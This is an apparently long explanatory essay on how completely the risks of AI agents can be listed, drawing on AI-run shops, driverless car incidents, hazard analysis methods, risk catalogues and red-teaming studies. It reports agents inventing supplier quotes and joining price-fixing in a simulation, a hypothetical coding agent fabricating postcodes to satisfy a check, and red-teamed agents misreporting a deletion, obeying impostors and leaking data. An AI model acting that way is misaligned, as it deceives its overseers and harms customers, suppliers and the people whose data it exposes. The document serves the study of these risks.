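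Unlike the office fridge, this deployment gave the agent employees, which created new kinds of harm. Etailment, citing Spiegel Online, reports that Andon Labs stepped in several times because the agent did not reliably follow labour law unless the staff watched for this themselves. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* cites an NBC News report that the agent tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan while using a website's country menu.

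The first dismissal came in August. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that the employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The agent had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the policy and reconsider whether the employee was a good fit. People at Andon Labs could review the decision and carry it out because Andon Labs, not the agent, formally employs the staff, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection.

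Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm in April, managed by Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini. Mona obtained the permits for food and outdoor seating and found the staff. Brooks (2026), in *The barista is human*, reports that Mona ordered 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves for the tiny café and often messaged the baristas outside working hours, which is frowned on in Sweden. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs as saying that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode.

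Andon Labs blames the repeated orders on memory: once an old order drops out of the text the model can process at one time, the agent has no record of it. Anthropic had already called memory a substantial challenge in the first phase of Project Vend. So the weakness was known, but its consequences depended on where the agent worked. In San Francisco it led to an attendance policy that nobody enforced, and in Stockholm to a shelf of surplus goods.

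Changing the model can change the list of risks even if the shop stays the same. Andon Labs runs a simulated vending business, Vending-Bench, in which no real customer can lose money. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model, invented competitors' quotes when it negotiated with suppliers, and proposed or joined schemes to coordinate prices. At one point it identified price-fixing as a possible breach of American competition law, but it later moved towards similar schemes. In the competitive version of the test, it paid customers only $8.54 in refunds.

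A list of risks based on the events of 2025 would have been full of discounts and free snacks, which lose the owner money. In the 2026 simulation, the task was again to run a vending business, but the model harmed customers and suppliers while the owner profited. This suggests that experience with one model is a poor basis for listing the next model's risks, although a simulation doesn't show how the model would treat real suppliers.

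### The conditions a car is designed for

Engineers have defined the domain of a driverless car far more carefully than anyone has defined the domain of a shop. SAE International, a standards body for the vehicle industry, uses the term *operational design domain* for the conditions in which a driving system is meant to work, which can include the area, weather, time of day and kinds of road and traffic. A company might specify ordinary streets in one city, by day or night, but not in snow. The car then has to detect when it is about to leave those conditions and bring itself to a safe stop.

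A driverless taxi is therefore confined in all three senses. It has one task, operates under stated conditions, and is permitted to do little more than steer, accelerate, brake and signal. If confining an agent ever makes its risks listable, it should do so for a driverless taxi.

The international standard ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with a kind of danger that older safety standards for cars largely left out. A car can cause harm with nothing broken, because every part works as designed and the design doesn't suit the situation. A camera in perfect order may fail to distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky. The standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas:

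| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| **Unknown** | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Engineers deal with area 2 by improving the design or narrowing the operating conditions. They search area 3 by driving and simulation, and each hazardous scenario they find moves into area 2. To meet the standard, they must provide evidence that the remaining risk is acceptably low, but they don't have to empty area 3. The standard therefore assumes that some hazards will still be unknown when the car goes on sale. Unlisted classes and unlisted paths belong in area 3, and a dismissed risk belongs in area 2.

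Narrowing the conditions in which an agent operates can prevent harm from hazards that nobody has listed, which improving its design can't do. A company that keeps its cars off the road in snow avoids both the snow hazards it knows about and those it has never thought of. But this works only for conditions that the company can detect and stay out of.

### A safe stop that injured someone

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then pulled towards the side of the road with the woman underneath, dragging her about 6 metres.

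Cruise had anticipated collisions with pedestrians. It had also anticipated that a car stopped in traffic after a crash endangers others, so its software could move the car out of the way, or keep it still when moving would be worse. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and had lost track of the woman's position. The software therefore pulled the car over. Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something, and would not have driven on without checking.

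A safeguard caused a listed harm in a way that was not listed. Pulling over is a sensible way to prevent a second collision, but here it caused the second injury. California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless operation later that month. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to change the software so that they would stay put after a crash like this one.

In its recall notice, Cruise estimated that a crash with a similar risk of serious injury could happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. An American who drives 13,500 miles a year for sixty years covers about 800,000 miles, so even at the higher rate, such a crash would happen about once in twelve driving lifetimes. People would hardly ever think to list it from their own driving experience. But a fleet covering two million miles a week would have one somewhere between every five weeks and once a year.

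### School buses and a power cut

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop sign is out. In the autumn of 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 times that Waymo's driverless taxis had illegally passed its buses. In December, Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars because the software could let a car that had slowed or stopped for a bus start moving again too early. The district reported more cases after Waymo changed the software.

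Every learner driver knows the danger of passing a stopped school bus, and Waymo had programmed its cars to stop for school buses. The risk was on the list and Waymo had tried to deal with it, but the safeguard didn't work well enough. A longer list would not have helped, though better testing with real buses might have.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation in San Francisco left about 130,000 customers without electricity and put out traffic lights across much of the city. Some Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service.

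Waymo had anticipated dark traffic lights. It says its cars treat a junction without working lights as an all-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. But a car that was unsure could ask a remote member of staff to confirm what it saw, a precaution Waymo had introduced when its fleet was small. With so many lights out at once, requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and the cars waited.

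The list included a single dark junction but not a city full of them. For one car, the two hazards differ only in size, but all the cars share the same staff, and in a citywide power cut many may need help at once. A test with one car at one junction would pass every time because it would not reproduce that demand. Waymo also could not have avoided the problem by excluding power cuts from the operating conditions, because the lights went out while the cars were already on the road.

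In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who had run out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries. Waymo said the car had braked from 17 miles an hour to under 6 before the impact. A child running into the road is perhaps the most familiar hazard in driving, and the collision happened even though the list of risks included it.

### How often do driverless cars crash?

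Despite these cases, driverless cars appear to have fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025, with those of human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or death. In Waymo's later figures, which cover 127 million miles up to September 2025, the reduction was 91%.

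Companies with driverless cars have to report even slight crashes to the American road safety regulator, while human drivers often don't report theirs to anyone. The researchers therefore compared crashes of similar severity and adjusted the human figures for crashes that never reached the police. They also left out motorways and gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most.

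Most of the researchers work for Waymo, which is a reason for caution, though the study appeared in a peer-reviewed journal and the crash reports are public. Insurance claims provide a partial check. In a 2024 study, researchers from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found 92% fewer claims for bodily injury over 25.3 million miles than they would expect from human drivers. Because the human average includes people driving old cars, they also compared Waymo with drivers of recent models that have automatic safety features, and still found a 90% reduction.

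Deaths are a harder problem. Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of driverless cars, has argued for years that the fleets have not driven far enough to show whether they kill fewer people than human drivers do. The arithmetic comes from Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), which uses a rate for American drivers of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If driverless cars were exactly as deadly, the probability of seeing no deaths in m miles would be

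P(0) = e^(−λm), with λ = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile

This probability falls to 5% when m is about 275 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive that far without a death before anyone could be 95% confident that it was no deadlier than human drivers. The 127 million miles driven through September 2025 are less than half of that.

The crash rate also leaves out any harm that doesn't involve a crash. On the day of the power cut, a car that held up an ambulance without touching anything would have added miles to the total but no crashes. Still, there is strong evidence that driverless cars injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do, even though they keep running into situations that their engineers had not thought of. Most of the harm on the roads comes from speeding, drink and inattention, which have been well-known dangers for a century. A car that avoids those can still be safer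 overall despite some unlisted hazards, provided that they stay rare and don't affect the whole fleet at once.

### Which restriction shortens the list?

Restricting an agent to one task does little to shorten the list of its risks. The single task of running a shop involved contract law, employment law, food permits and competition law, because a shop's dealings with people fall under all of them. A narrow purpose therefore gives only limited help to legislators who classify systems by purpose, as the EU AI Act largely does.

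Restricting the operating conditions rules out more risks, as long as the conditions hold. Keeping self-driving cars out of the snow, for example, removes every hazard of snow. But many conditions depend on other people or on equipment such as an electrical substation. Project Vend's office shop relied on the unwritten condition that its customers were colleagues who meant no serious harm. That condition did not hold in the newsroom.

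Restricting an agent's permissions is the most dependable way to shorten the list of risks, mainly because it removes whole classes of risk. A driverless car can't disclose a colleague's medical appointment or promise anyone a job, so its engineers never have to consider those harms. If the café's messaging system delivered the agent's messages only during working hours, late-night messages to the baristas would drop off the list too, whatever the agent wrote.

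Restricting an agent's permissions only partly solves the problem. An agent with few permissions can still act in a great many ways, as the Cruise collision showed, where the car controlled little more than its steering and brakes. An agent can also get around a missing permission by asking a person to act for it, as the shopkeeper agent tried to do when it offered an employee a job as a guard. Removing permissions also makes an agent less useful. For example, a buying agent that cannot open the mailbox will miss delivery notices.

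A short list of classes also lets people count the harms on it. Researchers can compare driverless cars with human drivers because nearly all the harm a car does comes from crashes, which police, insurers and regulators have recorded for decades. They can count crashes without knowing every way one can happen. Nobody could do the same for a buying agent with a company card and a mailbox. It can do harm in many more ways, and no one keeps count of most of them, such as the email about an employee's back operation.

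## How complete are the lists that analysts and published catalogues produce?

A company about to give an agent an email account and a company card doesn't have decades of accident records to learn from. It can analyse its particular system with methods that engineers developed for chemical plants and weapons, or it can start from a catalogue, a published list of risks that applies to many systems. Both approaches identify risks that a manager would miss without them. But two teams that analyse the same system often produce quite different lists, and most catalogues omit much of what the others contain.

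### Three ways to look for hazards

In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, a team examines how each part of a process could deviate from what it should do. Engineers at the British chemical company ICI developed the method in the 1960s. The team takes one section of a plant at a time and combines guide words, such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "as well as", with properties such as flow and temperature. For "no flow" in a cooling pipe, the team asks what could block the pipe, what would overheat and whether an alarm would sound. The guide words also work for the agent that buys office supplies. Applied to an order, "more" means too large a quantity. "As well as" means that the order brings something else with it, which might lead someone to the three-year commitment missing from the company's register. But a team can only study steps it knows about, and the agent chooses its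 steps while it runs.

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an analyst goes through a system's components and writes down how each could fail, why, what would follow and what would catch the failure. Reliability engineers working for the American armed forces introduced the method in the 1940s. In many versions, analysts also score each failure's severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10, then multiply the three scores to rank the failures. The buying agent's components include the stock spreadsheet, which could be out of date, and the payment service, which could charge twice. The language model is also a component, but its main failure mode is "chooses the wrong action", and that single entry covers almost everything the company is worried about. FMEA can also miss harm that happens while every component works as designed, which is the danger that ISO 21448 addresses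 in cars.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which treats an accident as a failure of control. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes how STPA moves from losses to hazards, then to unsafe control actions, and finally to the safety constraints that prevent them. A loss is an outcome that people want to avoid, and a hazard is a system state that could lead to one. The analyst draws a diagram of who controls what and what feedback they receive, then asks when each control action, such as "apply the brakes", would be unsafe.

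### A coding agent with a live database

Suppose an online shop lets a coding agent change its live order database. A developer asks the agent to copy all orders from an old table into a new one, then delete the old table. The shop wants to avoid two losses: customers not receiving what they paid for, and the shop being unable to sell. A database with missing orders is a hazard because it could lead to either loss.

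In the diagram, the developer instructs the agent, the agent sends commands to the database, the database returns results, and the agent reports back. The agent's two control actions are copying and deleting. STPA has four types of unsafe control action, and each produces something here:

| Type | What the coding agent might do | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| It does not take a necessary action | It leaves the old table in place, and part of the shop's software keeps adding orders there that nobody sees | The old table must accept no new orders after the copy |
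| It takes an action that is unsafe in the circumstances | It deletes the live table because it has mistaken the live database for a test copy | The agent's login for the test copy must not work on the live database |
| It acts too early, too late or in the wrong order | It deletes the old table before it has copied every order | The database must refuse the deletion until both tables hold the same number of orders |
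| It stops too soon or continues too long | It stops copying when the connection drops, and reports success | The copy must either finish or have no effect |

The analyst then asks why the agent might do each of these things. In STPA, a controller acts on its own model of the system, and many accidents begin when that model is wrong. For example, the live database and the test copy might have nearly identical names, or a dropped connection might produce no error message. Each explanation suggests a further repair. The analyst has identified four serious mistakes and a practical safeguard against each, which is a good result for an afternoon's work.

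But suppose that 212 of the orders have no postcode, and the new table requires one. The agent can't copy these orders, and the database blocks deletion of the old table until both tables hold the same number of orders. So the agent makes up 212 plausible postcodes and copies the orders. It then deletes the old table, and some parcels go to the wrong address.

The agent violated none of the four constraints, and the third gave it a reason to invent the postcodes. The analyst had listed the loss, customers not receiving what they paid for, but not this way it could happen. The analyst took the control actions from the developer's request, which mentioned copying and deleting but not making up data. A HAZOP team might have done better by applying the guide word "other than" to the copying step.

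This problem is smaller for the machines that engineers usually analyse. A brake controller can only apply or release the brakes, so the analyst can list all its control actions. The coding agent, however, can send the database any command. The analyst can treat this as one action, "run a command", which is too vague to analyse, or list specific commands without ever finishing. STPA requires the analyst to ask four questions about every action on the list, but the analyst still has to think of the actions.

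Longer lists also take longer to analyse. According to *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), an analysis of a small system with 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios that explain them. At 15 minutes each, analysing the scenarios alone would take 80 hours.

Some researchers therefore give part of the work to a language model. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to one such tool and finds hazards in the tool itself. For example, someone could tamper with the system description to steer the analysis, or the tool could email a report that still contains unresolved errors. Automation makes a long list practical to produce, but a company that relies on it must also list the risks of the tool.

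### When two teams analyse the same system

*Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) warns that the results of STPA, and safety analysis in general, depend on the opinions of the experts who carry it out. Some of the best measurements of this effect come from hospitals.

In *Is Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Reliable?*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2009) had two groups in a British hospital trust both analyse the use of two antibiotics that need careful dosing. The groups used the same method but worked separately, and only 17% of the failures they identified appeared on both lists.

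Switching to another method doesn't make the list complete. *Assessing the Validity of Prospective Hazard Analysis Methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared two workshops on the same clinic for patients taking drugs that prevent blood clots. One workshop used a healthcare version of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and identified 72 risks. The other used the structured what-if technique, in which a group answers prompts such as "what if this happens late?", and identified 61. Fewer than half of the risks on each list appeared on the other.

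If each risk matches at most one on the other list, the workshops shared at most 30 risks and found at least 103 between them. Even the longer list therefore contained at most 70% of what the two workshops found. Their findings also overlapped little with the risks that the clinic already knew about from staff interviews and investigations of past incidents. Some of the disagreement may be due to wording, since someone has to judge whether "wrong dose recorded" and "clerk misreads dose" are the same risk. Potts and colleagues also found that how a workshop defined its scope considerably affected its results, but they still concluded that neither method can provide a comprehensive list by itself.

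Results from engineering are more encouraging. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA Safety Analysis Methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2019) applied both methods to a car's forward collision avoidance system and obtained similar results. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) reports that in comparisons with older methods, analysts using STPA found every scenario that the older methods produced and many more. Leveson and Thomas are the method's leading advocates, so independent comparisons deserve more weight.

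An agent with a mailbox is more like a clinic, which depends on what patients, pharmacists and clerks say to one another, than like the collision-avoidance system, which has few actions and a clear purpose. A few studies can't settle how complete these lists are, but they give a company good reason to treat the list from a single workshop as only a sample of the risks.

In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) also applied FMEA and STPA to an AI product that generates images from text. They examined how its developers prepared data, how its models worked together and how people used it. Both methods helped to find social and ethical risks, though neither was designed to do so. They helped mainly because the researchers looked at interactions and processes as well as the model.

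*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) analysed a hypothetical agent working inside an AI company and identified causes of harm that a less structured analysis might miss. Both studies show that a structured method adds entries to a list. Neither had independent teams repeat the work, so they don't show how many more entries another team would have added.

Ziosi and colleagues point out that the older methods suit bounded systems that behave predictably and are harder to apply to general-purpose AI. They describe a newer approach that starts from features of the AI system, such as its abilities, its knowledge and what its surroundings allow it to do, and traces how these could lead to harm. They also find that many AI companies' safety frameworks concentrate on the model's abilities and tendencies, and cover less systematically how customers set it up and connect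 it to other systems. For the coding agent, this would mean studying how well it writes database commands while overlooking that its login works on the live database.

### What the catalogues contain

A catalogue lets a company use analyses that other people have done. The largest is the MIT AI Risk Repository, a free online database described in *The AI Risk Repository* (2024). Slattery, Saeri and colleagues built it by searching for published classifications of AI risks. They screened nearly 8,000 articles and selected 43 documents. Experts later suggested others, bringing the total to 74. The team copied out the risks, keeping the original wording where possible, and sorted them by cause and type of harm.

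The March 2026 edition of the MIT AI Risk Repository contains 1,725 entries, up from about 770 in August 2024, according to its *Repository Update* (2025). The database keeps separate entries for the same risk from different documents, so adding a document increases the total even if the document describes no new risks. The increase therefore doesn't mean that the number of risks more than doubled.

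The MIT AI Risk Repository sorts the risks listed in 74 documents into 24 subdomains, such as privacy, fraud and environmental harm. On average, a document covers eight of these. The narrowest covers one and the broadest 20, so a company that relied on any single document would miss at least four subdomains. Only 7% of the documents, about five, include risks from the interaction of several AI agents. The repository also finds that laws and other governance documents cover these multi-agent risks less well than established concerns such as security and privacy.

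The average of eight out of 24 subdomains probably overstates how complete the documents are. Slattery and colleagues developed the subdomains from the same literature, so a risk that none of the 74 documents mentions doesn't lower any document's score. The researchers didn't add the 24th subdomain, multi-agent risks, until 2025. The repository also excludes classifications that cover a single sector, which might be the most useful ones for a company whose agent works in a hospital or a bank.

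Other catalogues focus on agents. OWASP (2025), a non-profit best known for its lists of common weaknesses in web software, published a *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025. More than 100 security researchers, companies and other contributors worked on it for over a year, and a board that included people from the European Commission and the American standards agency NIST reviewed it. The entries include hijacking an agent's goals, misusing its tools, abusing its identity and privileges, and corrupting its memory.

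OWASP presents the ten entries as the most critical security risks and a "clear starting point", so readers should not expect them to be complete. The focus on security also favours harms that involve an attacker. The invented postcodes involved no attacker, stolen identity or misuse of a tool by an outsider. Research on agent security has a similar bias. Of the 50 papers that Chen and colleagues reviewed, 33 present attacks, defences or benchmarks, and only five are about audits or day-to-day operation. Experts who draw up a list from this literature will know more about attacks than about a developer's routine request that goes wrong.

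*AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, criticises lists that mix different kinds of categories. For example, "prompt injection", in which someone hides instructions in text that an agent reads, is a source of risk, while "unauthorised access" is a result, so a single incident can fall under both.

*AgentDoG* therefore classifies each incident by the source of the risk (eight types), how the agent failed (11) and the kind of harm (10), which gives 880 combinations. The laboratory used the scheme to build a benchmark and to train models that check an agent's actions.

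Some of the categories are catch-alls. One source of risk is the agent's inherent failures, which include faulty reasoning and choosing the wrong tool. One kind of harm is poor performance that the other kinds don't cover. The invented postcodes fit both categories, but an analyst who considered the combination "inherent failure, inaccurate information, poor performance" before release would be unlikely to think of them.

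La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026), in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, tried to anticipate harms that nobody has reported yet. They took 2,078 computer-based tasks from an American government database of occupations and used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to generate descriptions of what could go wrong if an agent did or assisted with each one. This produced 8,356 scenarios, to which they added 233 real incidents and failures. They started from an existing classification of generative AI risks and created new categories for scenarios that didn't fit. The resulting classification has 15 categories and 44 subcategories.

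This approach can find slow harms that a list based only on reported incidents might miss, because they rarely reach the news. In just over a fifth of the scenarios, workers lose their skills or their ability to supervise the agent, and most of these scenarios involve an agent that helps a person rather than replacing one. But GPT-4o-mini wrote the scenarios, so these proportions are poor evidence of how often each harm happens at work.

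The check on the scenarios also couldn't show whether any were missing. Forty-five workers rated the plausibility of 450 scenarios from their own occupations, giving an average of 4.03 out of 5. Such ratings can only help identify scenarios that don't belong on the list. The researchers say that their 15 categories cover all the scenarios, which is true because they added categories until every scenario fitted. They had also asked the model for at most five scenarios per task, so any further risks from a task could appear only if they came up elsewhere.

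*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) describes 70 kinds of risk, based on the auditing firm Eticas's own work on more than fifty AI systems in twelve sectors. It compares them with 18 other frameworks, including laws, standards and academic lists, and reports that only four directly cover risks specific to agents, all dating from 2025 or later. It finds only a weak match in the EU AI Act and none in ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The paper attributes this to timing, since legislators and standards bodies take years to agree on a text, while agents came into wide use in about eighteen months.

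The gap is probably real, but its size depends on how one matches the entries. The summary table in the same paper marks a fifth framework, from 2024, as a close match, but shows no match for the MIT repository, even though the repository has a subdomain for multi-agent risks and Eticas includes such risks in its agent category. Galdon Clavell and colleagues describe their comparisons as tentative, and a blank may just mean that the reviewers didn't find a similar enough heading.

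They also ran a check in the opposite direction, which few catalogues include, by looking in their own catalogue for each of the 12 risk areas in NIST's profile for generative AI. The catalogue covered seven areas directly and four in part, but omitted intellectual property. Comparing two lists can reveal omissions like this, but not a risk missing from both.

### Broad entries and specific entries

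How useful an entry is depends on how specific it is. The invented postcodes could come under any of several entries:

| Entry in the catalogue | Does it cover the invented postcodes? | What test does it suggest? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acts against its user's interests | Yes | None in particular |
| The agent puts false information into company records | Yes | Compare a sample of records before and after the agent's work |
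| The agent invents a postcode when one is missing | Yes | Give it 100 orders without postcodes and count the inventions |
| The agent invents a price when one is missing | No | Give it 100 orders without prices and count the inventions |

The broadest entry covers almost anything that could happen, so nobody can say the catalogue missed the incident, but an engineer who reads it the day before release won't know what to do. The entry about postcodes gives the engineer a specific test that takes an hour. An agent that passes this test might still invent a price, a date of birth or a customer's consent. Adding an entry for each of these would make the catalogue very long and still leave out any failure nobody had thought of.

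The published lists have the same problem. The tenth entry on OWASP's list is "rogue agents", which Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot* (2025) describes as compromised agents that show misalignment or act on their own against their original purpose. That description could cover many events, and it gives no specific way to test for them.

An entry in a list of risks has to be more specific than "privacy" before anyone can measure the risk. Galdon Clavell and colleagues take one specific risk, the leakage of personal data, and measure it using published results for a 2023 version of GPT-4. In the test, someone gave the model an email address early in a conversation and later tried to get the model to reveal it. Without examples of a model disclosing an address, GPT-4 never revealed it. The rate rose to 51% after one such example and 84% after three.

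But the same risk has other mechanisms. A model can also reproduce personal data that it memorised in training, which needs a different test. Eticas gives its worst grade when a model reveals 30% of the memorised data, compared with 60% of the data from the conversation. The threshold is stricter because the people concerned don't know that the model has memorised their data. One customer's data can also reach another customer, a mechanism that the catalogue lists but has no test for yet. An auditor who ran only the email test would get a precise result for one mechanism but learn nothing about the other two.

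Eticas gives a risk its own entry if one test procedure is enough to assess it. The firm splits a risk that needs two different methods and merges two risks that it would always test together. This rule is sensible for an auditor and keeps the catalogue to 70 entries, but it also ties the list to the tests that auditors know how to run. A risk for which nobody has a test procedure, such as an agent gradually changing how a company treats its suppliers, has no obvious place in the catalogue.

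Most of these catalogues have several levels, with broad categories at the top and specific entries underneath. From the broad categories, an analyst can see that false records are possible, and the specific entries include some tests. An analyst who stops at the specific entries will test for invented postcodes and prices and forget that these were only examples. The middle level is often the most useful for assessing an agent. A test at that level, such as comparing records before and after the agent's work, would catch invented postcodes, prices and dates, provided that someone looks at the right records.

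Long lists also take a long time to review. At ten minutes each, the MIT repository's 1,725 entries would take a company about 290 hours, or seven working weeks, while its 24 subdomains would take half a day. Most companies will review just the subdomains, so the detailed entries will help only those that already know what to search for.

### What a full checklist leaves out

Even an incomplete catalogue helps people to understand one another. Slattery and colleagues give the example of "privacy", which can mean that a model doesn't leak its training data or that people are free from government surveillance. If a provider and a deployer both write "privacy: addressed" in their registers, they may have dealt with different risks. A shared catalogue with definitions makes this misunderstanding less likely. Wording matters to users too. Workers preferred La Malfa and colleagues' categories to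 those in a recent classification of generative AI risks in 64% of the comparisons that weren't ties.

A catalogue also gives developers a minimum set of risks to consider. Slattery and colleagues recommend using the 24 subdomains as a checklist in design reviews. For the buying agent, this would have corrected the worst omission in the company's register, because the privacy subdomain includes the unauthorised sharing of personal data. Someone would have had to ask how the agent might share it, and the office mailbox is an obvious answer. Going through the checklist takes half a day, and a company that skipped it would have trouble explaining why. The EU's Code of Practice also names risks that signatories must consider for the most capable general-purpose models, which the AI Act classes as having systemic risk.

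Koessler and Schuett, whose 2023 work Ziosi and colleagues cite, recommend catalogues to reduce blind spots but warn that they can convey a "misleading sense of completeness". This warning applies particularly to agents. A company could install a good safeguard for each of OWASP's ten entries and still have an agent that invents postcodes. Its register would look excellent to a manager, an auditor or a regulator, but they could not tell from it whether anyone had thought about the company's own database.

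Slattery and colleagues also suggest that organisations can demonstrate due diligence by documenting how they deal with each relevant subdomain. This gives an auditor something definite to check, but a company gets no credit for identifying risks beyond the catalogue's 24 subdomains. A company that only wants to pass the audit has reason not to add any. An engineer who adds one creates work for colleagues and a written record that the company knew of the risk, which could be awkward if the harm later happens.

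An auditor can reduce this problem by asking how the company made its list as well as what is on it. The auditor could ask whether a second team analysed the system separately, what that team added, and which entries came from people who work with the agent every day. If the two teams' lists hardly overlapped, the company should look further before release, even if it has checked every risk in the catalogue. The register should also show known gaps, as Eticas does by leaving a visible empty slot when it has identified a mechanism but has no test for it. For the coding agent, the entry might read "changes to customer data during copying: not tested", and the developer would see it before giving the agent access to the live database.

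## Can testing find the risks that no list contains, or show how many remain?

Watching an agent work can reveal risks that nobody thought to list, such as the coding agent's invented postcodes. But a test can add to the list only if it covers situations the list leaves out and someone recognises the failure.

### Tests that start from a list

Many tests take both the situations and the definition of failure from a list of risks. In *Black-Box Red Teaming of Agentic AI*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2026) automated a form of red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The researchers, from the AI security company Enkrypt AI, began with seven kinds of risk, including privacy, tool misuse and access control. For each kind, their software wrote 120 conversations of up to five turns, designed to provoke a failure. They tried these on an AI restaurant receptionist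 that takes bookings and on a group of agents that gives advice about shares. They ran each system with four different language models, for a total of 6,720 conversations.

Another language model scored each conversation on five to seven yes-or-no questions about the type of risk being tested, such as whether the agent had disclosed personal data without authorisation. The share-advice system averaged 65 out of 100 for privacy risk. Both systems averaged 56.25 for "governance", which covers agents that pursue a stand-in for their real goal, such as a receptionist that cancels bookings to shorten a queue.

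A hundred and twenty conversations about privacy will explore more paths than people in most workshops would think of, so this approach is good at finding unlisted paths within a listed class of risk, but much worse at finding unlisted classes. If the receptionist invents a guest's phone number during a privacy test, the privacy questions may not cover that error, and the human reviewers might miss it because they concentrated on conversations with high scores.

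Kumar and colleagues replaced any scenario that drew no worrying response from a baseline agent, so the averages show how the systems cope with conversations selected to cause trouble. A score of 65 therefore also doesn't mean a 65% chance of a leak. Low scores aren't always evidence of safety either. With one of the models, the share-advice system scored zero for access control because of errors while the test was running.

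### Twenty researchers and six agents

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) left much more to the testers. They set up six agents with OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to tools, memory and messaging. Four ran on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual computer and email, could use the chat service Discord, and could rewrite its own instructions. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes as attackers.

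The researchers describe eleven cases, one of which they added after the two weeks. These are five of them:

| What the researchers wanted to know | What happened |
|---|---|
| Would an agent keep a stranger's secret? | It wiped its own email set-up and reported that the secret was gone, but the message was still in the mailbox |
| Would it protect personal data in its owner's emails? | It disclosed a bank account number and medical details |
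| Would agents obey people other than their owners? | They complied with most requests, and one handed over records of 124 emails |
| Would an agent recognise an impostor? | It eventually accepted one as its owner, deleted its own files and gave the impostor administrative access |
| Would agents get stuck in endless tasks? | Two of them exchanged messages for at least nine days, and some started background programs that had no end point |

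The researchers were looking for leaks and impostors, and OWASP's list already had entries for misused tools and abused identities. The loss of the email set-up was more surprising. The researchers were testing whether the agent would reveal a secret, and it kept the content to itself but destroyed the set-up while trying to get rid of the evidence. In another test, an agent mistook its own messages for those of a twin and began publishing its source code so that the two could compare. The pair that exchanged messages for nine days also designed a procedure for working together without being asked.

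The agents also showed less initiative than expected. They rarely acted on their own, even when their owners told them to, and usually asked for detailed instructions instead.

No list of questions would have picked up all of this. People noticed because they were reading what the agents wrote and checking what had happened to the computers. Shapira and colleagues argue that this kind of trial is suited to finding "unknown unknowns", because a single example proves that a weakness exists. Car engineers who follow ISO 21448 drive around in search of unknown hazards for a similar reason.

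But the trial can't show how common the failures are, and Shapira and colleagues did not intend it to. They did not record every unsuccessful attempt, so nobody can calculate a failure rate. The software was at an early stage, and scheduled tasks often failed to start. The testers were AI researchers whom the team had encouraged to make the agents fail, and office staff using agents for routine work would behave differently.

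The report also describes five cases in which the agents resisted attacks. In one, an agent refused every request to pass a malicious message to other agents. But several researchers failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded, so a few failed attacks are weak evidence that an attack is impossible.

### What a clean test shows

Estimating how often an agent fails requires a count of all the runs, including the uneventful ones. Suppose the agent that buys office supplies completes 300 test orders, chosen at random from the kind of orders it will handle, and reviewers find nothing wrong. If the agent fails with probability p on each order, independently of the others, the chance of n clean orders in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

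(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 orders without a failure, the provider can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. The same calculation produced the figure of 275 million miles that driverless cars would need to cover without a death.

If 500 companies each place 2,000 orders a year with this agent, a failure rate below 1% still allows up to 10,000 failures a year. To lower that limit to ten a year, the provider would need 300,000 test orders without a failure. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take one person about thirty years.

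The rule's advantage over a catalogue is that nobody has to name the failure in advance. If the reviewers examine everything the agent did and would recognise any harm, the 1% limit covers harms that are on no list, but if they only use a checklist, it covers only the harms listed there. Either way, it does not cover harm that no single order would reveal, such as employees gradually ceasing to check what the agent buys.

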